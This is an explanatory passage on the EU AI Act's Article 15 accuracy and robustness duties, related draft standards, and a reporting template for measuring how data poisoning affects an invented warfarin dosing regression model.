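Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the measures used to calculate it. Security measures must also, where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't specify which error measure to use or how much error is acceptable.

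Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Act's documentation rules in Annex IV go further, requiring suppliers to justify their measures for the particular system and to report expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups. A supplier of dosing software that reported only MSE would therefore have to argue that MSE suits dosing.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) includes medical devices in the later group, where dosing software would probably belong. Article 15 does not directly bind aircraft and road vehicles, because the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves them largely to their own safety laws.

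The EU relies on technical standards to supply the detail, and most are unfinished. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria. Its scope and contents list name no error measure, and its introduction says it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Their separate draft on accuracy, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set limits for doses or lane positions.

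The closest thing to a standard on measuring regression performance is draft 4213 from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2026). It specifies methods for measuring model performance on regression and three other kinds of task. Its published scope doesn't mention a particular error measure or poisoned data. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, still showed the draft as under development in July 2026.

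The definition of data poisoning used earlier comes from the US NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and is meant to give later standards and guides a common language. A report can use it to describe an attack, but it does not prescribe a measure of the damage to a regression model.

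### A one-page reporting template

Because the supplier chooses the measure, a regulator or customer needs enough detail to check that choice. The right-hand column continues the invented dosing example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use, and injury or failure | Starting dose of warfarin; bleeding or clots before the first blood test |
| Limits, reason and date | Over 50% too high or 40% too low; clinicians' judgement, fixed before any attack |
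| Primary measure and acceptance level | Share of patients outside the limits; at most 18%, the rate for doctors' own doses |
| Model and safeguards | Ridge regression, retuned after poisoning; 70 mg weekly cap in place |
| Trusted test set | 3,000 patients, including 300 who need low doses |
| Attacker | Adds records at a poisoning rate of 2%; knows the learning method |
| Attacks tried | Two that maximise MSE, one aimed at overdoses, one at underdoses; worst reported |
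| Training runs | 30 for each attack; typical run reported, highest rate 21.8% |
| Primary result | Clean 15%, poisoned 20% (95% interval 18.6–21.5%) |
| Patients who changed status | 210 became unsafe, 60 became safe |
| Result by direction | Too high: 9.0% clean, 15.7% poisoned. Too low: 6.0% clean, 4.3% poisoned |
| Worst-affected group | Low-dose patients: 35% clean, 65% poisoned |
| Mean of worst 5% of errors | Clean 85% of the correct dose, poisoned 140% |
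| MAE, for comparison with other studies | Clean 8.5 mg a week, poisoned 9.6 mg |
| Defence, on clean and poisoned data | None tested |
| Proven guarantee | None |
| What the result covers | Four attacks at a 2% poisoning rate, on patients like those tested |
| Decision | Do not use; test a defence and repeat |
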